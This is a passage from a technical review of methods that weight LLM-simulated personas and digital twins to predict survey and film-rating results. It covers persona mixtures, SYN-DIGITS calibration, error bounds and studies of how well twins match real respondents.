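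Wang and colleagues also tried adding a respondent who picks every option equally often, much like the artificial respondents that Fan and colleagues use. Across their main tests, this cut the squared error from 0.0142 to 0.0130 and the average number of personas with any weight from 106 to 52. They leave this respondent out by default because adding it gave slightly worse results on a measure of how far off the predictions were along the answer scale. The lower squared error fits the view that a mixture need only span the population's answers, since hardly anyone answers surveys at random.

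### Simulations with a known population

Wang and colleagues tested the regression on a population they had built from personas, so they knew its make-up. GPT-4o answered the 129 questions of the trust-in-science survey as each of 300 personas. The researchers then chose some of these personas at random, gave them random weights, and treated the result as the true population. They checked whether the regression could recover the selection and weights from the totals.

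In one set of simulations, the true personas made up 30% of the candidates. How well the lasso found them depended on the ratio of observations (the known shares for each answer option) to candidates. Wang and colleagues show runs at ratios of 0.617, 1.203 and 2.407. The lasso identified the true personas best at 2.407. At 0.617, it often gave weight to the wrong ones, but its predictions for new questions were only slightly worse. These ratios overstate the amount of data a little, because the shares for each question sum to one and the last can be calculated from the others. The survey's 517 options therefore provide 388 independent shares.

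Another set of runs left the true personas out of the pool, so every candidate was wrong. With ten candidates, the mixture still explained 93% of the variation in the true shares on new questions, and this rose to 99% with more candidates. In the run with the fewest observations, 13, it explained 98%.

These results support the claim that a mixture can predict well without containing the right personas, but the test was easy. Wang and colleagues call the success unsurprising because they randomly divided a single pool into true personas and candidates. Both groups came from the same attribute bank, and GPT-4o answered for both. Similarly, a pollster who randomly splits a sample of voters expects the two halves to give similar totals even without weighting.

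The random split also removes the main difficulty of a real persona mixture, that $\lambda_j$ for people and $\tilde\lambda_j$ for personas can differ. Here the "people" are personas, so the two are identical, and any oddity in GPT-4o's answers appears in both the target and the candidates. Wang and colleagues chose this design so that learnability would not affect the result. The simulations therefore test the regression under the assumption that the model can span the population's answers.

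In another set of experiments, Wang and colleagues made the candidates' answers more or less varied than the population's. They grouped the personas by how varied their answers were, then drew 30 true personas from one group and 30 candidates from a series of subject areas, starting with the least varied. Predictions were poor when the candidates had about half the entropy of the population, improved until the two were about equal, and became very slightly worse when the candidates had more. They suspect that extra variety gives the regression irrelevant patterns to fit, but they consider too little variety the more likely problem in practice. The evidence that simulated answers vary about half as much as human ones supports that view.

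### Results on real surveys

The main test used 14 waves of the American Trends Panel, Pew's survey of a nationally representative group of Americans. Each wave covers a topic, such as guns, privacy or family life, and has between 67 and 139 questions. Wang and colleagues used 85% of the questions to build the pool and fit the weights, then predicted the answers to the other 15%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model, played the personas.

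For comparison, they made 300 personas by simply asking a model for a diverse set suited to the survey's topic. They drew another 300 from PERSONA, a collection of profiles based on US census data. All three pools went through the same regression, so the differences come from the personas:

| Average over 14 surveys | Attribute-based personas | Personas from the topic alone | Census-based personas |
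|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error on new questions | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.029 |
| Equivalent miss per answer option | 12 points | 16 points | 17 points |
| Question entropy | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Cost per survey | $0.80 | $0.70 | $1.30 |

The attribute-based personas had the lowest squared error on all 14 surveys, ranging from 0.008 on the misinformation and global affairs surveys to 0.022 on automation. Their squared error was over 40% lower than the next-best pool's, but squaring exaggerates the advantage. The typical miss was about a quarter smaller, at 12 points instead of 16. A random sample of 1,000 people would usually be within two or three points, so the mixture is a rough substitute for a poll, although it costs less than a dollar and takes about half an hour.

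On the trust-in-science survey, replacing a plain average of the attribute-based personas with fitted weights cut the squared error from 0.0332 to 0.0087, or from a typical miss of 18 points to 9. Fitted weights did not make up for a poor pool, since personas generated from the topic alone still missed by about 17 points after the same regression. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered 300 times as an average American adult, it gave nearly the same answer each time and missed by 30 points. Most of the gain came from combining varied personas with fitted weights, at least on this survey, which is one of the two where the method's advantage was greatest.

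A pool that spans a population's answers should also represent groups within that population when reweighted. Wang and colleagues tested this on 22 groups in 13 of the surveys by fitting new weights to each group's known answers. The default method had a squared error of 0.0253. SubPOP-FT, a model that other researchers had trained on groups' answers to other waves of the panel, had an error of 0.0177 without using any answers from the wave in question. Adding the respondent who answers at random reduced the default method's error to 0.0192, which was statistically indistinguishable from SubPOP-FT's, but that respondent took around 40% of the weight. The personas alone evidently could not represent how divided many of these groups were.

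Wang and colleagues limit their claim to new questions within the same survey, with the same population, topic and time. They do not assume that a mixture fitted to one survey will work on another, and they call their trial on an unfamiliar topic a stress test. When a survey's questions are split at random, the fitting set usually includes some that are similar to the test questions. A recipe that links the two is then more likely to hold for both people and personas, so researchers should probably expect a miss larger than 12 points on a question unlike any they have fitted.

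They also propose two uses for the method as a benchmark. It needs no demographic data about the population, so it can help show when such data are necessary. It can also test whether building personas from census records or interviews improves the prediction, since those personas should predict better than a mixture that used neither.

The other use is to compare how readily different language models take on different points of view, by changing only the model. On the trust-in-science survey, GPT-4.1-mini did about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash, with squared errors of 0.0090 and 0.0087, while the smaller GPT-4.1-nano had an error of 0.0226. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is hard to explain with a theory based on variety, because its personas' answers were as varied as those from Gemini 2.0 Flash (an entropy of 0.446 against 0.445), but its error was nearly twice as large, at 0.0165.

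## The view that relations among questions must carry over

DeepSeek-V4-Flash's personas may have varied in ways that don't match how real people's opinions are related. If people who trust scientists also tend to favour vaccination rules, a pool of personas in which the two opinions are unrelated can mislead even if it is very varied.

Fan and colleagues argue that digital twins can be wrong about the individuals they copy and still be useful, provided that questions relate to one another among twins as they do among people. This is the main condition for success in their method, SYN-DIGITS, which explicitly applies synthetic control to digital twins. They presented the method at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, and revised it that October.

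### The missing half-column

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal have each rated a space film and a romance from 1 to 5, and a studio wants to know how each of them would rate its new romance set in space. A language model has played all three people and rated all three films. Stacking the people's ratings on top of the twins' gives a table with half a column missing:

| | Space film | Romance | Space romance |
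|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5 | 3 | ? |
| Ben | 1 | 4 | ? |
| Cal | 4 | 5 | ? |
| Ann's twin | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Ben's twin | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Cal's twin | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

The twins are poor copies. Ann prefers the space film, but her twin prefers the romance. Ben prefers the romance, but his twin prefers the space film. Still, every twin rates the new film, a space romance, halfway between the other two. If people do the same, the missing ratings are 4 for Ann, 2.5 for Ben and 4.5 for Cal, so Cal likes the new film most. If the studio used the twins' ratings directly, it would expect Cal to like it least.

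In this example the weights, one half each, sit on the films. Fan and colleagues also put weights in two other places, and each placement solves a different problem:

| Weights sit on | What the weights have to reproduce | What they then predict | Human data required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | The twins' answers to the new question | Each person's answer to the new question | Each person's answers to the reference questions |
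| People | The answers of a new person's twin | The new person's answers | Other people's answers to the same questions |
| Personas | The population's totals on the reference questions | The population's total on the new question | Totals only |

A method is a persona mixture only if it puts weights on personas. If it puts weights on questions instead, the analogy to synthetic control changes. The new question takes California's place, and the reference questions are the donors. The twins' answers correspond to the years before the law, and the people's answers correspond to the years after it.

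### Weights on questions

Fan and colleagues call the procedure in the film example fit-and-transfer. In their experiments it runs as follows:

1. Put every question on a common scale by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation (or by one, if that is larger). Do this separately for people and for twins.
2. Among the twins only, find the weights on the reference questions that best reproduce the answers to the target question.
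3. Apply those weights to the people's answers to the reference questions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale using the twins' average and standard deviation on the target question, since nobody knows the people's.

The simplest good version of step 2 is ridge regression, which chooses the weights $\beta_j$ that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\Big(\tilde Y_{i*}-\sum_j \beta_j \tilde Y_{ij}\Big)^2+\alpha\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

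Here $\tilde Y_{ij}$ is the answer of twin $i$ to reference question $j$, $\tilde Y_{i*}$ is its answer to the target question, and $n$ is the number of twins. The second sum discourages large weights. To set its strength, $\alpha$, the researchers hold back between three and twelve of the reference questions and choose whichever of four values gives the best predictions of people's answers to them. The prediction for person $i$ is then $\sum_j \beta_j Y_{ij}$, where $Y_{ij}$ is that person's real answer to reference question $j$. The researchers fit the weights, which are a recipe in the earlier sense, using only the twins' answers.

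The regression never pairs a twin with its person. Shuffling the labels, so that Ann's twin was listed as Ben's, would not change the weights or the predictions. Fit-and-transfer therefore depends on how each twin's answers to different questions relate to one another, and not directly on how accurately the twin represents its own person.

The exact condition concerns average answers. Imagine asking every person every question many times over and recording the averages in a table $M$, with one row per person and one column per question, and let $\tilde M$ be the same table for the twins. The row space of a table is the set of all answer patterns that can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of its rows. Fan and colleagues require

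$$\operatorname{row}(M)\subseteq\operatorname{row}(\tilde M)$$

This is the same as requiring every recipe that holds exactly for all the twins to hold for all the people too. The church-schools example breaks this rule because the personas answered the target question exactly as they answered the religion question, and people did not.

The twins must draw every distinction that people draw, though they may draw others too. Meeting this condition is not enough, because a recipe for the target question must also exist among the twins. If the twins' average answers varied in as many independent ways as there are questions, their row space would contain every possible pattern. The condition would then hold automatically, but the twins would have no exact recipe to transfer. Ideally, the recipe also spreads its weight over many questions, so that the noise in people's individual answers averages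 out.

Since neither requirement is likely to hold exactly, Fan and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error when both hold roughly. The proof uses a set of answer patterns that people and twins share. The limit grows as either group's answers vary more outside this set. It also grows when twins barely differ along a shared pattern that divides people, because the regression then has little to learn from. This is a realistic danger because simulated respondents tend to agree with each other too much.

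### Results for individuals

The main test used the 500 users and 250 held-out films described earlier, with GPT-4.1-mini playing the users. Fan and colleagues treated each film in turn as new and measured the correlation between predicted and actual ratings across users. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions tracked the differences between users perfectly, and a correlation of 0 would mean the predictions had no relation to those differences.

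| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Twins' own ratings | 0.349 |
| Twins also shown the user's ratings of the other 249 films | 0.406 |
| The user's average rating of the other films, with no twins | 0.439 |
| Fit-and-transfer with classical synthetic control weights | 0.444 |
| Fit-and-transfer with ridge regression | 0.516 |

Ridge regression, which takes under a second on one processor core, did much better than giving the language model the same ratings in its prompt. The language model evidently had trouble using the extra information.

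The user's average rating is a harder baseline to beat. It reflects only how generous the user is, yet it beat GPT-4.1-mini even when the model had all the ratings. This average alone therefore provides more than half of ridge regression's gain over the raw twins. The rest, from 0.439 to 0.516, requires the twins.

Classical synthetic control weights gained almost nothing from the twins. Fan and colleagues tested this by replacing the twins' answers with random numbers, and separately by shuffling real human ratings within each film so that each simulated user's ratings came from different people. Ridge regression's score fell to about zero in both tests. Classical weights still scored 0.438 and 0.436, because a weighted average of a user's ratings behaves much like a plain average even when the weights are meaningless.

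Negative weights make sense for questions. Someone who strongly supports a tax will tend to oppose its repeal, so a good weighted combination for the repeal question subtracts support for the tax. Classical weights can't do this because they must be non-negative. The argument for that rule is that non-negative weights on states or personas limit the blend to things that could exist. It has little force here, because a weight on a question is not a share of a population.

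A second test used Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans and their digital twins. Fan and colleagues used 123 of its questions and 13 ways of building the twins, with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the default twins could not copy the answers because their descriptions leave out the responses used for testing.

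| Twins | Raw correlation | After ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 0.058 | 0.299 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, given demographics only | 0.141 | 0.248 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, given a summary of the person | 0.175 | 0.285 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the full survey as text | 0.198 | 0.251 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, given the full survey as text | 0.203 | 0.254 |
| GPT-4.1, given the full survey in a structured format | 0.243 | 0.276 |

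The fine-tuned twins, which were trained further on the survey, went from the worst raw score of the 13 (0.058) to the best score after calibration. Their raw answers barely predicted which people would give high answers to a new question, yet the relations among their answers were the most useful of all. This is the best evidence for the view. The improvement is far too large to be chance, though the twins' lead over the others is less certain because the standard errors are around 0.02.

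Ridge regression improved all 13 sets of twins, which then scored between 0.248 and 0.299. Classical weights made three of the 13 worse. Richer descriptions and the larger model helped the uncalibrated twins considerably, but most of that advantage disappeared after calibration. The improvement was smallest for GPT-4.1, the strongest of the three models at this task before calibration, so calibration might help a current model less.

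Even the best of these correlations is low. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation between people. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports that its twins reach 87% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. The two results are compatible because a twin can score well on accuracy by giving the typical answer to every question, which does not raise the correlation across people.

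Correlation also ignores whether predictions are too high or too low overall, so Fan and colleagues report a second score, the typical error divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. Predicting the true average for everybody would score 1. Ridge regression scored 0.959 on the films, compared with 1.092 for the raw twins. On Twin-2K-500, the best method for each set of twins scored between 1.02 and 1.20, all worse than predicting the true average.

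The cause is step 4, which takes the average and spread from the twins. On the typical question, the default twins' average answer was off by about 0.36 of a human standard deviation, and their answers were only about three-quarters as spread out as people's. Fit-and-transfer doesn't correct the average, because people's standardised answers to each reference question average zero. A weighted sum of those answers also averages zero, so the mean prediction over everyone is almost exactly the twins' own mean. Weights on questions can therefore improve a forecast of who will like a film more than others do, but not a forecast of how popular the film will be.

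### Weights on people

Swapping the table's rows and columns lets the same regression predict the answers of someone who has a twin but has answered none of the survey's questions. The regression finds weights on other people's twins that reproduce the new person's twin, then applies those weights to the other people's real answers. The relations that must carry over are now those among people instead of those among questions, so people must relate to one another as their twins do.

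Recovering how people resemble one another proved harder. For the default GPT-4.1-mini twins, ridge regression raised the correlation from 0.181 to 0.231. For the film users, the best of ten methods raised it from 0.026 to only 0.081. The fine-tuned twins, which had been the best source of relations among questions, were the worst of the six sets tested on Twin-2K-500, and the best method raised their score from 0.033 to 0.091. Twins that preserve how questions go together can still lose how people resemble one another.

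These scores adjust for the fact that nearly everyone gives higher answers to some questions than to others. An earlier version of the paper did not make this adjustment and reported a score of 0.847 for the default twins. Most of that score presumably reflected differences between the questions rather than knowledge of the person.

### Weights on personas

Opinion polls usually publish totals rather than each person's answers, which rules out the other two methods. For this case, Fan and colleagues fit a persona mixture close to the classical kind, with non-negative weights that sum to one. They also include the artificial respondents mentioned earlier, which they call dummy atoms. Each answer option has one atom that always picks it. The predicted share for an option is the total weight on the twins who pick it plus the weight on its atom, which adds the same amount for every question.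 Fan and colleagues compare the atoms to the intercept in a regression, which captures what all the questions have in common, and the twins to the slopes.

The fit minimises the average squared distance between predicted and real distributions, plus a penalty on $\sum_i w_i^2$, where $w_i$ is the weight on twin $i$. This penalty favours spreading weight evenly over many twins, which the L1 penalty that Wang and colleagues use can't do. The atoms are not penalised, so the fit can put as much weight on them as the data support.

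#### The limit on the error

Theorem 5.1 in the October version builds on the identity that split a mixture's error into a human gap, a misfit and a persona gap. In outline, and leaving out constants, it states that

$$D(P_*,\hat P_*)\;\lesssim\;\min_{c}\Big[\sqrt m\,\lVert c\rVert\,\tau+\Delta_{\text{people}}(c)+\sqrt n\,\lVert w\rVert\,\Delta_{\text{twins}}(c)\Big]+\text{noise}$$

The left side is the distance between the population's true and predicted distributions on the target question. On the right, $c$ is any recipe whose coefficients sum to one, $m$ is the number of reference questions, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares.

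The number $\tau$ measures coverage, meaning the distance that would remain on the reference questions if the researcher had an unlimited supply of such twins, together with the atoms, and weighted them ideally. Its multiplier depends on the recipe. With 100 reference questions, the multiplier is 1 for a recipe that uses them all equally and 10 for one that copies a single question. A target question that resembles only one known question is therefore risky, because the prediction depends entirely on how well the mixture fits that known question.

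The two $\Delta$ terms are structural defects. $\Delta_{\text{people}}(c)$ is how far the population departs from the recipe, and $\Delta_{\text{twins}}(c)$ is how far a typical twin does. The same recipe appears in both, so the limit is small only if a single recipe roughly holds for both the population and a typical twin. The noise comes from the finite number of twins and the finite number of answers from each.

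Wang and colleagues emphasise coverage, but the example of personas A, B and C showed why coverage is not enough. Theorem 5.1 includes these personas' disagreement about the target in the term $\Delta_{\text{twins}}$.

The theorem also helps explain why dummy atoms are useful. An atom gives the same answer to every question, so it satisfies every recipe whose coefficients sum to one and adds nothing to the twins' defect. Atoms also take some of the weight that would otherwise go to the twins. In the experiments with atoms, the reported weights imply a multiplier on the twins' defect of roughly 2 for opinion questions and 3 for films. Without atoms, the fit put heavy weight on a few twins and the multiplier was about 7 or 8.

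#### Results for populations

Fan and colleagues tested the mixture on 489 five-option opinion questions from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew survey questions. Most questions had thousands of human respondents, so sampling error in the human totals was small. They also tested it on the ratings of all 500 films, again holding out one film at a time. The same 2,058 GPT-4.1-mini twins answered for both populations, although the human film ratings and survey answers came from different people.

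The results use four distances, and lower is better for all of them. Total variation is the share of the population that would have to change its answer for the prediction to be right. The other three compare cumulative shares, such as the share giving three stars or fewer, so they account for the order of the options. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance (KS) is the largest gap between cumulative shares, CDF-ℓ1 is the sum of the gaps, and CDF-ℓ2, which the fit minimises, is the square root of the sum of their squares.

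| | Twins and atoms | Atoms alone | Weighted twins alone | Unweighted twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA, total variation | 0.1701 | 0.2256 | 0.2755 | 0.3311 |
| OpinionQA, KS | 0.1489 | 0.2098 | 0.2388 | 0.2879 |
| OpinionQA, CDF-ℓ1 | 0.2704 | 0.4279 | 0.4112 | 0.4966 |
| OpinionQA, CDF-ℓ2 | 0.1777 | 0.2683 | 0.2779 | 0.3349 |
| Films, total variation | 0.1760 | 0.1835 | 0.3083 | 0.3840 |
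| Films, KS | 0.1219 | 0.1663 | 0.1979 | 0.2807 |
| Films, CDF-ℓ1 | 0.4226 | 0.6728 | 0.5870 | 0.9202 |
| Films, CDF-ℓ2 | 0.1842 | 0.2803 | 0.2708 | 0.4158 |

Twins and atoms together had the lowest error on every measure, 45% to 57% below the unweighted twins, though the abstract on the conference's website gives a range of 50% to 90%. The larger figures come from measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which rises sharply when a prediction gives almost no chance to an answer that people do choose. Unweighted twins often produce such predictions, and adding atoms automatically corrects them.

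Atoms alone predict nearly the same distribution for every question, so they forecast nearly the same spread of ratings for *Toy Story* as for the least popular film in the set. Yet their total variation on films was 0.1835, compared with 0.1760 for the full method and 0.384 for unweighted twins. About 96% of the full method's improvement over unweighted twins came from a forecast that ignores which film it is about. Someone who saw only the fall from 0.384 to 0.176 could easily have credited the personas with the improvement.

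Personas helped on the other measures. Adding them to the atoms cut the error on films by 27% on KS and 37% on CDF-ℓ1. The CDF-ℓ1 figures mean that ratings had to move by an average of about 0.21 stars to match the real distribution with personas, and 0.34 without them. On OpinionQA, personas reduced the error by 25% to 37%, depending on the measure. The likely reason for the difference is that the 500 most-rated films have ratings of a similar overall shape, which atoms can copy, while personas help to show which films people like more. Total variation counts a rating as equally wrong whether it is off by half a star or three stars, so getting the general level right does little to reduce it.

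A mixture should therefore have to beat a constant forecast as well as its own unweighted personas. The constant forecast is easy to make, since it needs only the human answers to the reference questions.

The fitted weights also raise doubts about what the mixture represents. Atoms, simulated respondents who pick the same option (say, the second) on every question whatever it asks, made up 53% of the weighted population on OpinionQA and 37% on films. The weight on the twins was as concentrated as if only 119 of the 2,058 had shared it equally. Such a mixture can forecast the total on a single question, but it is a poor source of simulated individuals and of correlations between answers.

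### Measuring whether relations carry over

Fan and colleagues support their main condition with an alignment statistic. They find the answer pattern that accounts for the most variation among people, then the one that accounts for the most of what remains, and so on, and do the same for twins. The statistic is the average squared cosine of the angles between the spaces spanned by the first $r$ patterns of each. It is 1 if the two spaces are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal.

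Two unrelated sets would still overlap a little by chance. Fan and colleagues prove that if one set points in a random direction, the expected alignment is $r/d$, where $d$ is the number of questions. With 250 films, a random pattern's expected alignment with any other pattern is 1/250, or 0.004.

| Leading patterns compared | Films | Expected by chance | Twin-2K-500 (average of 13 sets) | Expected by chance |
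|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.940 | 0.004 | 0.804 | 0.008 |
| 5 | 0.477 | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.337 | 0.080 | 0.418 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 0.352 | 0.200 | 0.491 | 0.407 |

The leading pattern among the twins is very close to the leading pattern among people. For films, the alignment is 235 times what chance would give, but chance is a weak baseline. Film raters probably differ mainly in how generously they rate, which would explain why a user's average rating predicts so well. A simulator whose users differed only in generosity would likely pass the same test with one pattern. The agreement is much weaker beyond the first few patterns, where subtler tastes would show.

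Alignment is only a proxy for the condition. The condition concerns the average answer each person would give if asked repeatedly, but researchers usually have one answer from each person, which combines that average with chance variation. Fan and colleagues also replaced missing answers with the question's average before computing the patterns, which may have distorted them slightly. The condition can hold even when alignment is low, because a pattern that ranks third among people could rank thirtieth among twins and still be present. High alignment does not guarantee that the condition holds for a particular target question, which may depend on a minor pattern that barely affects the statistic. Including that question in the calculation would require the human answers that the researcher is trying to predict.

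The statistic also seems to be of little help in choosing which twins to use. Alignment on the leading pattern ranged from 0.486 to 0.891 across the 13 sets of Twin-2K-500 twins, but the sets' correlations after ridge regression differed by only about 0.05.

The random-number and shuffling tests are better evidence because they show what happens to predictions when the relations among questions disappear. Fan and colleagues conclude from them that calibration can't fix twins whose answers are unrelated to the individuals. That is a little too strong for weights on questions, since relabelling whole twins would change nothing. Shuffling each film's ratings separately destroyed both the link to individuals and the relations among films, but only the loss of those relations affects the regression.

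An earlier version of the paper tried a safeguard that a researcher could use on a new question. It kept the twins' raw answers if the reference questions predicted the target poorly among the twins. At the best threshold, this raised the correlation for the default twins to 0.252, from about 0.20 when the method always transferred. The threshold was chosen on the same questions used to compute the score, so the gain is probably overstated. The safeguard can detect when the twins' answers show no usable relation, but not when a relation that holds among the twins fails among people. In the church-schools example, the twins' fit is perfect, so the safeguard would not catch the error.

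The error limits for individuals cover only linear versions of fit-and-transfer, and the whole method applies only to ratings, numbers and multiple-choice answers. Fan and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing calibrated simulations label them as model predictions and disclose the reference data. They also recommend that consequential decisions still be based on human data.

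## The view that personas should resemble real people, and the choice of which to include

Most people who build personas want each one to answer like the person it describes. For example, they describe a retired nurse in Ohio because they hope to get a retired nurse's answers, and much of the work in the field has gone into improving such descriptions. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues need a persona to answer like anyone in particular.

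### The case for likeness

If each persona answered exactly as the real people of its type do, a weighted mixture could give the right answer to every question, which the other two views can't guarantee. As in Shi and colleagues' account, a population's answer to any question is an average over the types of people in it, weighted by the size of each type. With one persona of each type that says yes exactly as often as its people do, weights equal to those sizes reproduce this average, even for a question that has nothing in common with the reference questions. The researcher needs no rule linking old questions to new ones, and could take the weights from a census. Each weight would also be a share of the population, so a weight of 0.1 on the nurse would mean that a tenth of the population is like her.

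Abadie advises economists to keep only the donors they believe are most similar to the target. Ferguson and Ross (2020), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, explain that a blend of very different donors can be badly biased when outcomes don't depend linearly on the donors' characteristics.

This rule has to be adapted for personas. California is a single unit, so a good donor resembles California. But the members of a population disagree with one another, and if every persona answered like the population as a whole, the pool would contain only middling personas. Each persona should instead resemble some real member of the population, and every kind of member should have a persona. Shi and colleagues require something close to this of donors.

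Abadie and colleagues also left out states with strong tobacco policies, because sales there no longer showed what happens without such a law. The nearest equivalent in a persona is a detail that moves the model's answers away from those the real person would give. Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues report in *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that Luz de Araujo and colleagues found in 2025 that irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, could cut a model's performance by up to 30 percentage points. However, that study tested models on tasks with right answers, not on opinion surveys.

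### From demographics to twins

Researchers have tried to make personas resemble real people by giving the model more and more information about each person. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early model, detailed backstories of Americans. These "silicon samples" came close to the matching groups' answers on some surveys, according to *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026). In 2024, Moon and colleagues built personas from an anthology of backstories.

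People with the same demographics still disagree, and even a perfect simulator couldn't tell them apart if it knew only their demographics. Fröhling and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Hwang and colleagues in which people with the same basic demographics had agreement scores of around 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Park and colleagues therefore interviewed 1,052 people and built a simulated version of each from the interview. According to Fröhling and colleagues' summary of the results, personas built from interviews predicted people's survey answers best, those built from earlier survey answers did about as well, and those built from only age, gender, race and political ideology did much worse. The digital twins in Twin-2K-500 are also built from long questionnaires.

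### How closely twins match their people

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran a thorough test using the LISS panel, which repeatedly surveys the same Dutch households on subjects from health to religion. They built twins of 500 panel members from the members' backgrounds and their answers before 2023. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 then predicted the same people's answers to the panel's regular 2023 surveys. The ranges below cover all three models, except in the first row, which covers only GPT-5.4.

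| What the model knew about each person | Answers exactly right | Distance from the human answer shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.8% | 0.530 |
| 34 background facts | 48.6–51.5% | 0.365–0.409 |
| The same, plus a summary of earlier answers | 49.7–52.8% | 0.338–0.370 |
| The same, plus the earlier answers closest in meaning to the question | 51.0–53.4% | 0.301–0.338 |

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two sets of shares are identical and grows as they differ more. Giving GPT-5.4 everything known about a person raised exact matches by only about five points but reduced the distance from the human shares by 42%. The twins therefore improved the estimates of the totals much more than the predictions for individuals.

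The totals are therefore weak evidence that the twins resemble the individuals, because shuffling the twins among the people would ruin the individual matches without changing the totals. Jia and colleagues also clustered the people by their answers, did the same for the twins and compared the two groupings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, 11 of the 12 combinations of model and description scored 0.011 or less, and the best scored 0.133. Their sample favoured panel members with the most answers on file, so twins of people with fewer answers would probably do worse.

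The twins' totals were closest to the human totals on family, politics and religion, where background facts and past answers are quite informative, and furthest from them on leisure and personality.

A simple regression can predict individuals' answers better than a language model given the same facts about them. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) took 340 people from the 2022 General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, and gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash six facts about each person, such as age, education and party. The models then predicted each person's answers to two questions about vaccines. Huang and Lee scored agreement with the real answers on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and a near miss gets partial credit. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.43. A regression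 that used the same six facts, but had the advantage of learning from other respondents' real answers, scored 0.34 on one question and 0.48 on the other. It was reliably ahead in four of the six comparisons with the models.

The personas also matched some groups much less closely than others. On whether vaccines are safe, Claude Sonnet 4.6's personas were off by an average of 1.62 steps on a five-step scale for Republicans and 0.60 for Democrats. All three models were less accurate for Republicans.

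With weaker models, a demographic description may not help. Taday Morocho and colleagues gave two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B, eight facts about each American respondent to the World Values Survey and asked them 31 questions. Overall, the descriptions did not clearly improve the answers compared with using no persona, and in many cases they made them worse. Results for most questions hardly changed. The answers got worse on a few questions and for groups with few members in the survey.

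### Contested questions

Jia and colleagues found that twins were most accurate where people largely agree, while Fröhling and colleagues found that personas were most useful where people are divided. These results are compatible because the first is about individuals and the second is about totals.

If 95% of people say yes to a question, a model that always says yes predicts the answers of 95% of individuals correctly. If persona descriptions lead it to say no for 20% of people, its estimate of the share who say yes is off by 15 points. When a question splits people evenly, personas that answer at random reproduce the even split but are wrong about half the individuals.

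Fröhling and colleagues tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families on two American and two German surveys. From each survey they took the ten questions with the most varied human answers and the ten with the least varied. Each persona consisted of five answers a real respondent had given to other questions. With personas, the models' totals were closer to the human totals on the most varied questions than on the least varied, and without personas the reverse was true. The test left out all the questions between these extremes, so it provides little evidence about ordinary questions.

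Jia and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they advise researchers to trust twins most for totals on questions where people are likely to agree. They measured accuracy for individuals, and on such questions a description can easily make the totals less accurate.

Fröhling and colleagues also compared ways of choosing the five answers. Taking those most correlated with the target question among real people worked best. Asking the language model which answers would be most informative worked less well, and its choices often changed when it was asked again. However, the correlation method needs people's answers to the target question or to one much like it, and these are normally unavailable when building a mixture.

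None of these tests comes close to establishing the guarantee that resemblance would provide in theory. Personas don't have to resemble people in the totals to be useful, since the fine-tuned twins in SYN-DIGITS gave the best predictions after calibration even though their raw answers barely tracked those of their human counterparts.

### Hong Kong from American personas

Wang and colleagues directly compared the importance of the personas' range with that of their likeness to real people. They tested their method on World Values Survey data for the United States, Great Britain and Hong Kong, telling the model each time which place the personas came from. The typical error was about 12 points for the United States and Great Britain and 16 for Hong Kong. They then replaced the Hong Kong personas with the American ones and refitted only the weights to Hong Kong's known answers.

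On average, the American personas predicted Hong Kong's answers to new questions better than the Hong Kong personas did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the American pool's greater variety, but the difference in variety was small. Average question entropy was 0.572 for the American pool and 0.548 for the Hong Kong pool, and each figure varied by about 0.02 between runs.

The result also has a limit, which supports using personas that resemble the target population. American and Hong Kong answers are strongly correlated (0.85), so on many questions a pool that suits one public will roughly suit the other. On the questions where the two publics differed most, both pools did worse, and the Hong Kong personas outperformed the other pool more often. Those questions would matter most to a researcher who wants to know what is distinctive about Hong Kong.

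Neither pool contained anyone's real data. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote and played the personas in both, and Wang and colleagues note that its answers lean towards American opinion. The test compares two sets of invented people whose descriptions mention different places, so it gives little reason to think that American personas would beat twins built from Hong Kong interviews.

### Real detail and invented detail

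Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, show what can go wrong when a language model supplies a persona's details. They started with census records for 1,000 people in each American state, which gave only age, sex, race and state. Language models then added facts such as income and occupation, followed by subjective traits such as political views and pastimes. In the most elaborate version, a model wrote a free-form life story for each person. They made about a million personas with six open models, all now old.

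In one simulation, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the personas and then voted as them in the 2024 presidential election, which the Republican candidate won. The bare census personas came closest to the real result. The more the model had added to the personas, the further the vote moved towards the Democrats, and with full life stories every state voted Democratic. The drift remained when one model wrote the personas and another played them. The more elaborate personas also gave more progressive answers to questions about cars, college degrees and entertainment, although Li and colleagues had no human answers to compare those with.

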